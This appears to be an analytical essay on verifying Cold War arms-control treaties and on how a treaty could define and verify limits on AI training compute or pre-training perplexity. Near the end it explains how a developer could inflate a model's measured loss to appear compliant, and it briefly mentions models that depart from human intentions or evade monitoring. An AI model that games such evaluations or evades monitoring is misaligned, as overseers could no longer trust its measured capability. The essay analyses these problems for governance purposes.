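A government can privately raise a suspicion that is far too weak to justify an accusation, but it needs a forum for doing so. From 1973 the United States and the Soviet Union could use the Standing Consultative Commission. Their negotiators also tried to reduce the number of open questions by signing agreed statements on what ambiguous terms meant and by counting weapons according to features that a satellite could see.

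### What the Commission could do

The ABM Treaty provided for the Commission, which opened its first session in Geneva in May 1973. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it wanted, according to documents that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee published in 1979. The two teams met at least twice a year. Either commissioner could ask for an extra session, and the two could write to each other between sessions.

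The treaty required the commissioners to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". A government could therefore raise something odd without alleging a breach. The other side had to consider the question but did not have to answer it, because the treaty had governments provide information "on a voluntary basis". Nobody could rule on the result. The commissioners took turns presiding, and each team followed instructions from its own capital. On the American side, the president decided which questions to raise.

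The Commission could, however, write detailed procedures. In July 1974 Kissinger and Gromyko signed its rules for dismantling old missile launchers. When a submarine with replacement launchers left for sea trials, the Soviet Union had four months to finish dismantling the old ones. It had to dismantle each one so thoroughly that restoring it would take longer than building a new one. Sidney Graybeal, the first American commissioner, said the United States got about 80 percent of the detailed requirements it had asked for.

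The Soviet Union missed this four-month deadline in 1976. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told senators that he had no evidence that the Soviets had ever had more working ICBM launchers than the Interim Agreement allowed. Senator Muskie asked whether missing the deadline was not at least a technical breach of the agreement, since the procedures were there to protect it. McCrory replied that he was not a lawyer. Graybeal said that the procedures were legally binding in their own right. The Soviet Union had therefore committed a violation by missing the deadline, although it had not exceeded the launcher limit.

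The regular reports that the procedures required could also correct American estimates. The Soviets had to start dismantling older launchers once they reached 740 submarine launchers. In 1975 American analysts expected them to report six above that level. The Soviets reported 23, and the analysts then confirmed the higher figure. The columnist Jack Anderson later presented this as a Soviet violation, but the Soviets had already begun to dismantle 34 old launchers to offset the new ones.

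### Privacy

Under the Commission's regulations, its proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Graybeal thought this privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous case before outsiders concluded that the agreements were "coming unglued". Robert Buchheim, his successor, told the senators that the Soviets were as preoccupied with not being called liars and cheats around the world as Americans were with catching them cheating. He said the Soviets would put up with the word "cheating" in a Commission meeting but not "out in the street".

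Muskie complained that because the Commission's proceedings were private, the American public heard specific charges in the press and only general assurances in reply, and was more inclined to believe the charges. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *SCC* called the Commission "little known, poorly understood, and centrally important". In February 1978 the American government published a summary of the compliance questions, and the Soviets objected the next month. Graybeal insisted that the privacy rule had never given either commissioner a veto over what the American government could publish. That may have been clear from the negotiating record, but a Soviet official who read only the regulation would have had reason to think the Americans had broken it.

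### Three disputes under SALT I

In 1973 the United States noticed that the Soviet Union was building additional silos of a new design at its missile bases. The Interim Agreement forbade either side to start building fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, so if these silos were for missiles, the Soviet Union was breaking the agreement's central limit. The Soviets said that the silos were hardened launch control posts. The two sides kept discussing them through 1975 and 1976 while American agencies gathered more intelligence, and in early 1977 the United States closed the case because it had concluded that the Soviet explanation was true. A public accusation of cheating in 1973 would have been mistaken and damaging.

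The Soviets had a similar complaint about American silos. American crews had long put shelters of 300 or 700 square feet over Minuteman silos while working on them. In 1973 they began using prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, with four to twelve in place at any time, each for between ten days and four weeks. The Soviet Union called this deliberate concealment, which the Interim Agreement prohibited. The United States answered that the shelters only kept out the weather.

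The American explanation was probably honest, but the Soviets had reason to object. The agreement did not require either side to change its "current construction" practices, but that provision would have protected the old shelters better than the new ones, which were nearly four times as large. Satellites also could not see through the shelters, whatever their purpose. Graybeal called this the only real and legitimate Soviet concern. In 1977 the United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half. The Soviets still objected, and in May 1979 the United States stopped using them. The two governments then agreed in SALT II not to cover ICBM silos with shelters that impeded verification.

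The most delicate case involved the SA-5, a Soviet missile for shooting down aircraft. The ABM Treaty forbade testing air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode", meaning roughly against ballistic missiles, but did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974 an SA-5 radar seemed to be tracking Soviet ballistic missiles as they came down toward a test range. This could have been the first step in turning the SA-5 into a missile defense, or a way to measure the missiles' flight precisely. A working missile defense would have needed visible changes to the rest of the system, and the United States saw none.

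The United States had made its own case harder in April 1972 by stating a reading of the phrase "in an ABM mode" that exempted radars used for range safety or for taking measurements. The Soviets replied that they had tested no air-defense radar in an ABM mode and that the treaty did not limit radars used for those purposes. Graybeal recalled that they mentioned the American statement, and he conceded that it "may have hurt us". The radar activity stopped soon afterwards.

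The Soviets may have stopped the tests only to avoid a quarrel, so their stopping does not show that the tests were illegal. But the United States got them to stop without having to prove a violation or, according to Graybeal, reveal how it knew about the tests.

The Commission also handled several smaller questions.

| Question | Raised by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 177 retired Atlas and Titan I launchers in the United States | Soviet Union | The United States supplied details of their condition; SALT II later exempted them by name |
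| A new missile-defense radar on Kamchatka | United States | The Soviets said the site was already a test range in 1972; the two sides agreed to treat it as one and clarified how to add others |
| A net over a silo at a Soviet test range | United States | The Soviets denied that the rule applied, then removed the net |
| Surplus Soviet launchers for testing missile defenses | United States | The launchers were out of use, but the Soviets had wrongly reported that they had followed every dismantling step |
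| An unfinished missile-defense site in Montana | Soviet Union | The United States showed photographs from before and after it dismantled the site |
| New warning radars in Massachusetts and California | Soviet Union | The United States supplied technical data, and the Soviets took note |

Buchheim said that these disputes took up only a small part of the Commission's time, and that the Soviets made sure about half of that time was spent on American conduct. Graybeal thought the Soviets had raised the Atlas and Titan launchers mainly to balance American complaints. They could have learned from county records that some of the silos now belonged to farmers. But Buchheim admitted that some of the launchers were substantially intact and that the United States had not dismantled them as rigorously as it required of the Soviets. He said Americans saw nothing wrong with this because they thought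 of themselves as "the good guys".

Buchheim also told the senators that in every case the Soviets had either stopped what they were doing or later information had removed the concern. This conclusion was convenient for the administration he worked for, which was trying to get SALT II ratified. Senator John Glenn feared that the same motive would make an administration slow to raise violations after it had spent millions of dollars promoting a treaty. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unresolved suspicion would fester and undermine the agreement. Both incentives exist, but the one Graybeal described is probably stronger only if the suspicion is likely to become public anyway.

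### The 1980s

The Commission settled much less after 1980, and the Reagan administration blamed the Soviet Union. The charges in the administration's January 1984 report to Congress followed "numerous diplomatic exchanges", according to the Reagan Library. In a later message, published by the American Presidency Project, Reagan said that the Soviets had still not explained those issues satisfactorily or taken enough corrective action. In a directive of early 1987, published by the State Department, he added that he had raised his concerns with Mikhail Gorbachev in person in Geneva and Reykjavik, and that nothing had changed.

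The Soviet government denied the charges and made its own. Soon after the January 1984 report, it gave the United States a memorandum accusing the Americans of noncompliance, as the Foreign Office minister Richard Luce told the British Parliament (Hansard (1984)). Luce said the American report showed areas where the Russians had "laid themselves open to accusations" of contravening the intentions of some agreements, a much milder claim than saying they had violated them.

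In February 1985 a Soviet spokesman called the American charges groundless and said Washington was trying to "poison the atmosphere" before new arms talks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985). In June the official news agency Tass called the charges "mythical and imaginary" and accused the United States of seeking a one-sided military advantage, the Los Angeles Times reported. In December Tass complained that they lacked "any concrete facts", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S. ‘Song, Dance’*.

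The complaint about missing facts was partly justified in the telemetry dispute, because the United States refused to name the channels it needed. It was not justified in the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute, where the United States gave detailed reasons and the Soviet commissioner replied with a false explanation, which a consultative body can do little more than record.

Everard, in *Arms Control Discourse*, puts more of the blame on Washington. He argues that the first Reagan administration played down the Commission and that public allegations of cheating made useful discussion there harder. Everard is a severe critic of the administration, and he overstates the neglect, since the United States raised both the radar and telemetry issues in the Commission in 1983. His point about publicity is stronger, because Buchheim had predicted in 1979 that the Soviets would respond badly to public name-calling.

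But the main trouble probably lay outside the Commission. In 1979 Graybeal expected the Soviets to work hard to clear up compliance questions as long as they thought the SALT agreements served their interests. The same was true of the Americans. By 1983 the Interim Agreement had expired and the United States had refused to ratify SALT II, so neither government had much reason to make concessions to save the agreements.

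In July 1986 the Commission held a special session at Soviet request, after Reagan announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits. The Americans offered to deploy no more strategic missiles and bombers, and no more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, but the Soviets refused. On 28 November the United States exceeded a SALT II ceiling by deploying its 131st bomber equipped for cruise missiles. Nobody disputed the date or the aircraft, because the treaty already specified which bombers counted.

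The question about air-defense radars had returned by then. Reagan's 1987 directive said that the Soviets had often operated such radars at the same time as missile-defense equipment. It found the evidence "insufficient fully to assess compliance" but also concluded that the Soviet Union had "probably" violated the ban on testing in an ABM mode. These two findings are hard to reconcile. The directive also counted as evidence the Soviets' failure to satisfy American concerns with their answers in the Commission.

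### Agreeing on a meaning in advance

Agreed statements are meant to settle such questions before anyone builds or tests anything. SALT II came with both agreed statements and "common understandings". In the text published by NTI, they take up far more space than the articles they explain. President Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed all of them along with the treaty, so the two labels made no obvious difference to their force.

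For example, the treaty limited missiles with several "independently targetable" warheads. Under an agreed statement, warheads qualify if, after leaving the booster, they can steer toward separate targets using a computer and small engines or aerodynamic surfaces. The statement also covers any other devices "which may be developed in the future" for the same purpose. The list of specific technologies makes existing missiles easy to classify. The clause on future devices stops a designer from avoiding the limit with a new mechanism, but the parties can still disagree about what that mechanism does.

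A unilateral statement does not bind the other side, as in the SS-19 dispute, because the other side has not signed it. Graybeal warned the senators that silence "does not mean agreement", because a government that says nothing keeps the most freedom to act later. Glenn wanted the Senate to make its approval of SALT II conditional, so that the United States could abandon the treaty if the Soviets ignored American unilateral statements. The threat of withdrawal would have given the Soviets some reason to comply, but it would not have obliged them to.

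Unilateral statements work better when a government is describing its own plans. Senator Jacob Javits gave the example of the United States declaring that it would keep sharing nuclear information with its European allies. If the Soviets ratified the treaty after hearing this, they could hardly complain later that the Americans had misled them. The SA-5 statement was riskier because it described what both sides could do. The Soviets could cite it to defend their own conduct, while it gave the Americans no enforceable right.

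Clear definitions can also help a state evade a treaty's limits. Graybeal believed in agreed definitions of what a treaty limits, but he opposed numerical limits on what counted as testing "in an ABM mode" because the Soviets could design their tests to stay just inside them. He took the same view of telemetry, saying that the vague ban on impeding verification would make it easier for the United States to challenge Soviet conduct than a list of channels would. This proved wrong once the Soviets encrypted most of their data, because the Americans could complain but could not cite a rule that settled the argument. His advice is sounder for radar tests, where a designer has many ways to stay just below a number.

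Negotiators can also leave a definition to the commission. SALT II counted as a heavy bomber any future type that could do the job as well as existing ones, and left the Standing Consultative Commission to agree on the criteria. Graybeal said that American officials had trouble agreeing on such criteria even among themselves and had not yet tried to negotiate them with the Soviets. He warned against "solving" treaty disagreements by passing them to the Commission, although he thought the negotiators had used it properly in this case.

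### Counting missiles by type

SALT II set lower ceilings for launchers of missiles with multiple independently aimed warheads. Satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone, so the treaty relied on test flights, which the other side could observe.

1. If a state flight-tested a type of missile with two or more such warheads, all missiles of that type counted as multiple-warhead missiles, even if the state had also tested the type with one.
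2. If a launcher contained or launched a missile of that type, the treaty treated it as a multiple-warhead launcher.
3. All other launchers of the same type then counted too, except those used for tests and training.

The Soviet Union had tested its SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 missiles with both single and multiple warheads. Suppose it had 300 silos for one of these missiles and put the single-warhead version in 60 of them. The rule would count all 300 as multiple-warhead launchers, 25 percent more than the true number of 240. But American analysts would no longer have to guess which silos held which version, so a wrong guess could not lead them to accuse the Soviets of cheating.

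Errors under the counting rule are normally on the safe side, overstating the number of warheads. A state cannot hide a multiple-warhead missile by claiming that it carries only one. It could evade the rule only by deploying a type that it had tested with several warheads without the other side noticing, or had never tested that way, though few generals would want to rely on an untested missile.

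The type rule worked less well where launchers for different missiles looked alike. At Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, two missile fields in Soviet Ukraine, silos for older single-warhead missiles stood near very similar silos for SS-19s. Under a common understanding, every ICBM launcher in both areas counted toward the multiple-warhead ceilings. The negotiators must have known that this count was inaccurate, because they would not have needed the clause if all the silos had already qualified under the general rule.

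They also tried to prevent the same problem with later launchers. If either side built, converted or substantially altered a launcher after the treaty took effect, the launcher's visible design had to show whether it was for a multiple-warhead missile. Programs already underway were exempt. In November 1978 the Soviets complained of a similar difficulty with American silos. They said they could not tell launchers for the single-warhead Minuteman II from those for the multiple-warhead Minuteman III, and that the shelters over the silos made this worse.

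The rule was meant to limit multiple warheads, but it slightly encouraged states to deploy them in silos that already counted as multiple-warhead launchers. Once a silo counted that way, its owner gained nothing under the treaty by keeping a single-warhead missile in it. A state that wanted the most firepower for its quota would replace that missile with one carrying multiple warheads.

### Telling bombers apart

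Bombers raised a different problem, because air forces use the same basic airplane for several jobs. SALT II named the American B-52 and B-1 and the Soviet Tupolev-95 and Myasishchev as the existing heavy bombers. Every airplane of these types counted unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a heavy bomber's work. These differences had to affect what the airplane could do, and the other side had to be able to see them with its own satellites and other sensors. A lack of bomb-bay doors might qualify, but a painted label would not.

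The Soviet Union had 31 Myasishchev airplanes that it used as tankers. It agreed to make them observably different from bombers within six months after the treaty entered into force, but the treaty never did. Without those differences, an American analyst might count the airplanes as bombers while a Soviet official sincerely regarded them as tankers.

For existing types of heavy bomber, the treaty accepted a weaker sign of which ones carried long-range cruise missiles. Any difference visible from outside was enough, even if it did not affect what the airplane could do. A state could therefore have marked some bombers and secretly equipped others with the missiles. The compromise was reasonable because both kinds still counted as heavy bombers and cheating would have affected only the lower ceilings.

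The treaty made an exception for the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting airplane closely related to the Tupolev-95. Under an agreed statement, it did not count as a heavy bomber in its current configuration, and the Soviet Union could go on improving it for hunting submarines. The exception avoided one dispute but could easily have caused another, because better engines or a larger weapons bay would help an airplane bomb cities as well as hunt submarines.

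### One bomber force under two rules

START counted launchers and also assigned each type of missile a number of warheads. A deployed SS-18, for example, counted as ten warheads. The agreed numbers for bombers were deliberately low. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, although the United States could equip it to carry twenty. The corresponding Soviet bombers counted as eight and could carry sixteen. A bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons it could hold.

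New START counted missile warheads more accurately, using the number actually on each missile, but it counted every deployed nuclear bomber as one warhead. The table applies both rules to an imaginary American force of 60 bombers. Forty can carry 20 cruise missiles each, and the other 20 can carry 16 bombs each.

| Measure | 40 cruise-missile bombers | 20 bombers with bombs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
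| Weapons the bombers can carry | 800 | 320 | 1,120 |
| Warheads under START | 400 | 20 | 420 |
| Warheads under New START | 40 | 20 | 60 |

START's rule counts about 38 percent of the weapons this force could carry, and New START's counts about 5 percent. Inspectors who instead counted the weapons aboard on an ordinary day would have found none, because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers in peacetime. New START's figure of one per bomber was therefore higher than the number normally aboard, but far lower than the number that could be loaded within a few days.

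The discount for bombers also had a strategic reason. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and have to get past air defenses, so they are less suited to a surprise attack than missiles are. The low count encouraged both sides to prefer them, but it could also lead to a larger arsenal. Suppose a country at New START's limit of 1,550 warheads took 20 warheads off its missiles and added 20 bombers, each able to carry 20. Its official count would stay the same, while the number of weapons it could deliver would rise by 380. The warhead limit allowed this, although the cost of bombers and the separate limit on deployed missiles and bombers made it less attractive.

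Both governments had openly accepted the discount, so doing this would not have been cheating. It would also be hard to call it circumvention, because the negotiators wanted to favor bombers. But people outside the negotiations could easily misunderstand the official figures. A country with 1,450 warheads on missiles and the 60 bombers in the table would have reported 1,510, which was under the limit. Someone who counted every warhead the force could carry would get 2,570 and might conclude that the country had broken the treaty by more than a thousand warheads.

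### The converted bombers and submarine tubes

Counting rules also create disputes over what a state has to do to an item before it no longer counts toward a limit. New START limited each side to 800 deployed and non-deployed missile launchers and heavy bombers. To meet this limit, the United States converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons and disabled 56 missile tubes on its submarines, four on each of fourteen boats. The treaty let a state remove converted items from the count if they could no longer use nuclear arms or ballistic missiles and if the other side could confirm this.

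When the limits took effect in February 2018, Russia's foreign ministry said that it could not confirm the American conversions. The United States had declared a total of exactly 800, which would rise to 897 if the 97 converted items still counted. The United States maintained that its conversions met the treaty's requirements.

The United States had the better argument about what conversion meant. A shipyard could presumably restore a disabled tube by replacing the missing parts, but the treaty allowed conversion as an alternative to destroying a launcher. If a tube still counted whenever it could possibly be restored, conversion would have meant almost the same thing as destruction. The United States also did not hide what it had done, so this was not a case of cheating.

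Russia's argument was stronger on whether it could confirm the conversions. Satellite images cannot show the inside of a submarine's missile tube or a bomber's wiring, and a conversion that can be reversed quickly needs repeated checking. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The treaty's wording was also awkward, because whether a conversion counted depended partly on whether the other side could confirm it. A state could abuse this by refusing to be satisfied, much as a state testing missiles under SALT II could abuse its freedom to decide which data verification required.

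The treaty had a Bilateral Consultative Commission for such questions, but like the older Commission it could not impose an answer. Russia agreed to extend New START in 2021 with the complaint still open, which suggests it did not consider the converted items a serious military danger. Russia was still making the complaint when it suspended its participation in 2023.

New START expired in February 2026, and the United States may now lawfully restore the bombers and tubes. If it did so within weeks, Russia would have a stronger case that the conversions had been superficial. This would still not prove a violation, because the treaty required only that the converted items be unable to use nuclear weapons at the time, however quickly they could be changed back.

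## What a limit on AI training compute has to define

A limit on AI training compute would cap the number of operations that computers perform to train a model, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Satellites cannot photograph these operations, whereas they could count most of what earlier arms control treaties limited. No binding international agreement limits training compute, but a few laws base companies' extra duties on it. The people who wrote those laws have already faced many of the questions that a treaty would have to settle.

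### From parameters to operations

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, the first and usually the largest stage, it learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text, over trillions of examples. Each prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Correcting the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The usual estimate is therefore

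training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models use only some of their parameters on each token, and for these the formula should count only the active parameters. If a model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 200 billion are active, a company that used the total would overstate its compute eightfold.

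Suppose a treaty bans training any model with more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A company pre-trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and the company's software rewards good results. Some of the training text is synthetic, meaning a larger model wrote it. The table adds up the compute the company might have to count, in units of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its last column applies the European Commission's approach.

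| Activity | Compute | Running total | Counted by the European Commission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion) | 1.80 | 1.80 | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning, 20 percent more | 0.36 | 2.16 | Yes |
| Writing 5 trillion synthetic tokens with a model of 400 billion active parameters (2 × 400 billion × 5 trillion) | 0.40 | 2.56 | Yes, unless the text is public |
| An earlier pre-training run, abandoned halfway | 0.90 | 3.46 | No, if only its lessons were used |
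| Training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens | 3.60 | 7.06 | No |

A company that thinks "training" means pre-training can honestly report 1.8 and believe that it has complied. A government that agrees about everything the company did, but follows the European Commission's approach, will get 2.56, which is 28 percent over the ceiling.

### Where the count starts and stops

The EU's AI Act counts the computation used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before its release. The European Commission reads this broadly but thinks a complete list of these activities is impossible because training methods change too quickly.

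The European Commission's rule on synthetic data counts text that the company generated and then discarded. If the company in the example kept 5 trillion of 10 trillion tokens, generating the text with the larger model would add 0.8 instead of 0.4. But the rule excludes publicly accessible synthetic data, because it is hard to tell apart from other public text. The company could therefore take 0.4 off its total by publishing the tokens. This would be a loophole in a treaty, though using it would let rivals train on the same text.

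Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one, makes the biggest difference to the count. The European Commission does not count the compute that went into the larger "parent" model. In the example, the count is 2.56, even though the company could not have trained its model this way without the 3.6 that went into the parent. Counting the parent would close this gap, but a company that trains ten small models from one large one would then have to count the same 3.6 ten times.

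Lawyers already disagree about the European rule. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, states that a distilled model carries the compute of the original. The annex to the guidelines suggests that it does not. The firm may have relied on a different passage, which treats everything a company does to a model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a specialist firm can read a new and fairly detailed document in a way that conflicts with its annex, two rival governments could disagree about the meaning of a shorter treaty.

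Failed runs are hard to classify too. The European Commission does not count work that improved the model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as discarded experiments. If a run crashes and engineers restart it from a saved copy, the work up to that copy should count because it is in the final model, but it should not count if they start again from nothing. An outsider watching the chips would see much the same activity in both cases.

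A ceiling also needs a rule for when one model ends and another begins. The European Commission's approach treats the large pre-training run and everything the same company later does to the model as parts of one model's lifecycle. If the company in the example had stopped at 1.8 and then added 0.05 of reinforcement learning every month, it would pass the ceiling in the fifth month, perhaps long after the model's release. A company that merges models has to add up the compute used to make all of them.

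According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a second company that modifies the model becomes responsible for it if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. This rule is sensible for deciding who has to fill in the paperwork, but it would be dangerous in a treaty, because one company could stop at 1.8 and another could add 0.5 without either being responsible for the total of 2.3.

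### What an outsider could measure

Suppose that a foreign government learns that the company ran 10,000 chips for 60 days and that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed, the chips would perform 5.2 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so the government assumes that they ran at 30 to 50 percent of their peak. Its estimate is therefore 1.6 to 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the ceiling is near the middle of that range.

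The three main ways of counting the compute in the example all give totals inside that range. If the chips did nothing else during the 60 days, a total of 1.8 means they ran at 35 percent of peak, 2.16 means 42 percent, and 2.56 means 49 percent. The government could not tell a lawful run from an unlawful one unless it knew the utilization to within a few percentage points.

The European Commission has had to make the same kind of guess. Its guidelines include a model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The Commission assumed 50 percent utilization and estimated the training compute at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. At 30 percent, the estimate would have been about 4 × 10²³ FLOP.

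Number precision widens the range further. Computers can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and many chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second. If the foreign government does not know which format the company used, its range becomes 1.6 to 5.2. The European Commission counts operations equally at any precision. A treaty could instead count an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, which would reduce the count for 8-bit pre-training from 1.8 to 0.9.

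Even a perfect record of what the chips did might not match the legal total. Engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them. If they repeat every prediction step, the chips perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and pre-training takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations instead of 1.8 × 10²⁵. The European Commission does not count the repeated work, so an inspector who did would wrongly accuse the company of a violation.

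The company's own figure is also inexact. The European Commission accepts any estimate that the company believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported number. If a treaty copied this margin, a company that reported 1.8 might have used between 1.26 and 2.34. Any report between about 1.54 and 2.86 would leave it unclear whether the company had exceeded the ceiling. The margin is six times as wide as SALT II's 5 percent limit on changes to missiles. It is reasonable for a regulator that only wants to know which companies to supervise, but a ban would need better records or a wide buffer below the ceiling.

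### The thresholds in force

None of the existing laws caps training compute. A company that crosses one of their thresholds may continue training but takes on more duties.

| Law | Threshold | What the count includes | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ floating-point operations | Pre-training, synthetic data, fine-tuning and similar work | The company must notify the European Commission and manage "systemic" risks |
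| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The original run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | Transparency duties |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Follows California | Follows California | Published safety protocols |

The example is well above the European threshold and below California's on every count in the earlier table, even the one that includes the larger model. The definitions only matter for models near a threshold, but a ceiling would probably lead many companies to train models close to it, since each would want the best model it could lawfully train.

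California's law covers integer as well as floating-point operations, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The EU's text mentions only floating-point operations, so a company that trained partly with integer operations could argue that those did not count in Europe, although this would plainly defeat the purpose of the threshold.

New York changed its definition of covered models before the law took effect. The version signed in December 2025, according to JD Supra, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing. It also covered models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Under a dollar threshold, a company that owns its chips has to decide what price to charge itself for using them. The amended law follows California's definition, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets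 a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 1 January 2027 as the date it takes effect. The two states will then use the same definition, but New York gave up its explicit rule on distillation to match California.

The EU also adopted an amendment to its AI Act in May 2026. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes it as a response to problems such as missing technical standards. The European Commission can also change the compute threshold by itself, without a new law. It listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission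 had not committed to an update, even though dozens of models would soon exceed the threshold, which was set in 2023.

California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP may be too high to cover some of the world's most capable models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than that in a single training run, many of them far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) in the Chinese outlet 机器之心. The article adds that these included models that advanced the frontier. California counts later reinforcement learning along with the original training, so whether these models fall below the threshold depends on what McCandlish meant by a single run.

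Unlike all of these laws, a treaty would have no court above the parties. The European Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act definitively. Between governments, guidelines like these would be only one side's statement unless both sides signed them.

The technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in November 2025 that would limit AI training. The treaty remains a proposal, and Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that officials in Brussels were still only looking toward a global AI deal in late November 2026.

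### Perplexity as a yardstick

Companies keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute, so a fixed ceiling restrains them less each year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed on 22 November 2026 that companies measure the model instead. They would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behavior. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). These limits would be voluntary promises between companies.

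Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. At each position in the text, the tester takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. The average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower loss means better prediction. A loss of 0.69 in natural logarithms corresponds to a perplexity of 2, which is equivalent to an even choice between two tokens each time. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at about this level on OpenAI's scale.

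A limit on loss per token is hard to apply across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.625, and only the second seems to have crossed a limit of 0.69. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this difference.

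The gap of 0.175 in the example equals more than a year of progress, even at OpenAI's faster recent rate. The evaluation group METR calculated that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own codebase, so other companies cannot repeat the test, but Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could easily put together a shared dataset.

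They worry more about manipulation. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A company could inflate a model's loss far less obviously. If the limit prohibits a loss below 0.69, a model with a true loss of 0.65 violates it. The company could make the model give one token in every thousand about 10²² times less probability than it should. This would raise the average loss by 0.05 to 0.70, and the model would appear to comply.

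A company can also make a model seem less capable than it is without intending to cheat. Larsen and colleagues mention companies that train models to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps, which may make them worse at predicting the next token. Auditors could read the training code and retrain the model briefly to check whether it is more capable than it seemed. Someone would still have to judge why the company chose its training method, and the proposal does not say who.

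Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his figures, which use Anthropic's own scale of overall capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

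Kaplan also argued that companies could worsen their loss figures with almost no downside, and that a limit on pre-training would push them toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. He would also track the finished model's capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would catch more of what matters, but each added measure needs its own definition, and a company that passes two tests and fails a third will have reason to dispute the one it failed.

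Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as a first step that companies could improve later. That seems right for a voluntary standard. As the only test in a treaty, it would be worse than a compute ceiling, because a model's owner can change the model's perplexity after training but not the amount of compute already used to train it.

### Counting chips, declaring sites and exchanging data

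Treaty drafters could avoid some of these problems by limiting chips instead of training runs, much as SALT II counted missiles by type. They would choose a standard chip and agree on how many standard chips every other type was worth. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the standard one with 16-bit numbers and six times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Ten thousand of the new chips could count as 20,000 standard chips or 60,000. The drafters could agree in advance to always use the higher figure. This would overstate some computing power, but nobody would have to guess what the chips were doing.

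A chip count can also show how much training a site could do. At 50 percent utilization, 10,000 of the chips in the earlier example would reach the ceiling of 2 × 10²⁵ in 46 days, while about 1,270 would need a year. A treaty could exempt smaller sites and require governments to declare the larger ones. This works only if companies cannot pool several small sites for one run, so the treaty would also have to define when chips in different buildings count as connected.

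Declared sites would help less than they did with missiles. Inspectors could count the chips in a building, but the same chips can be used to train a model one month and run it for customers the next. The site's legality would depend on its use, as with the radar at Krasnoyarsk. A finished model is also easier to hide than a missile, because it is a file that its owner can copy to another country.

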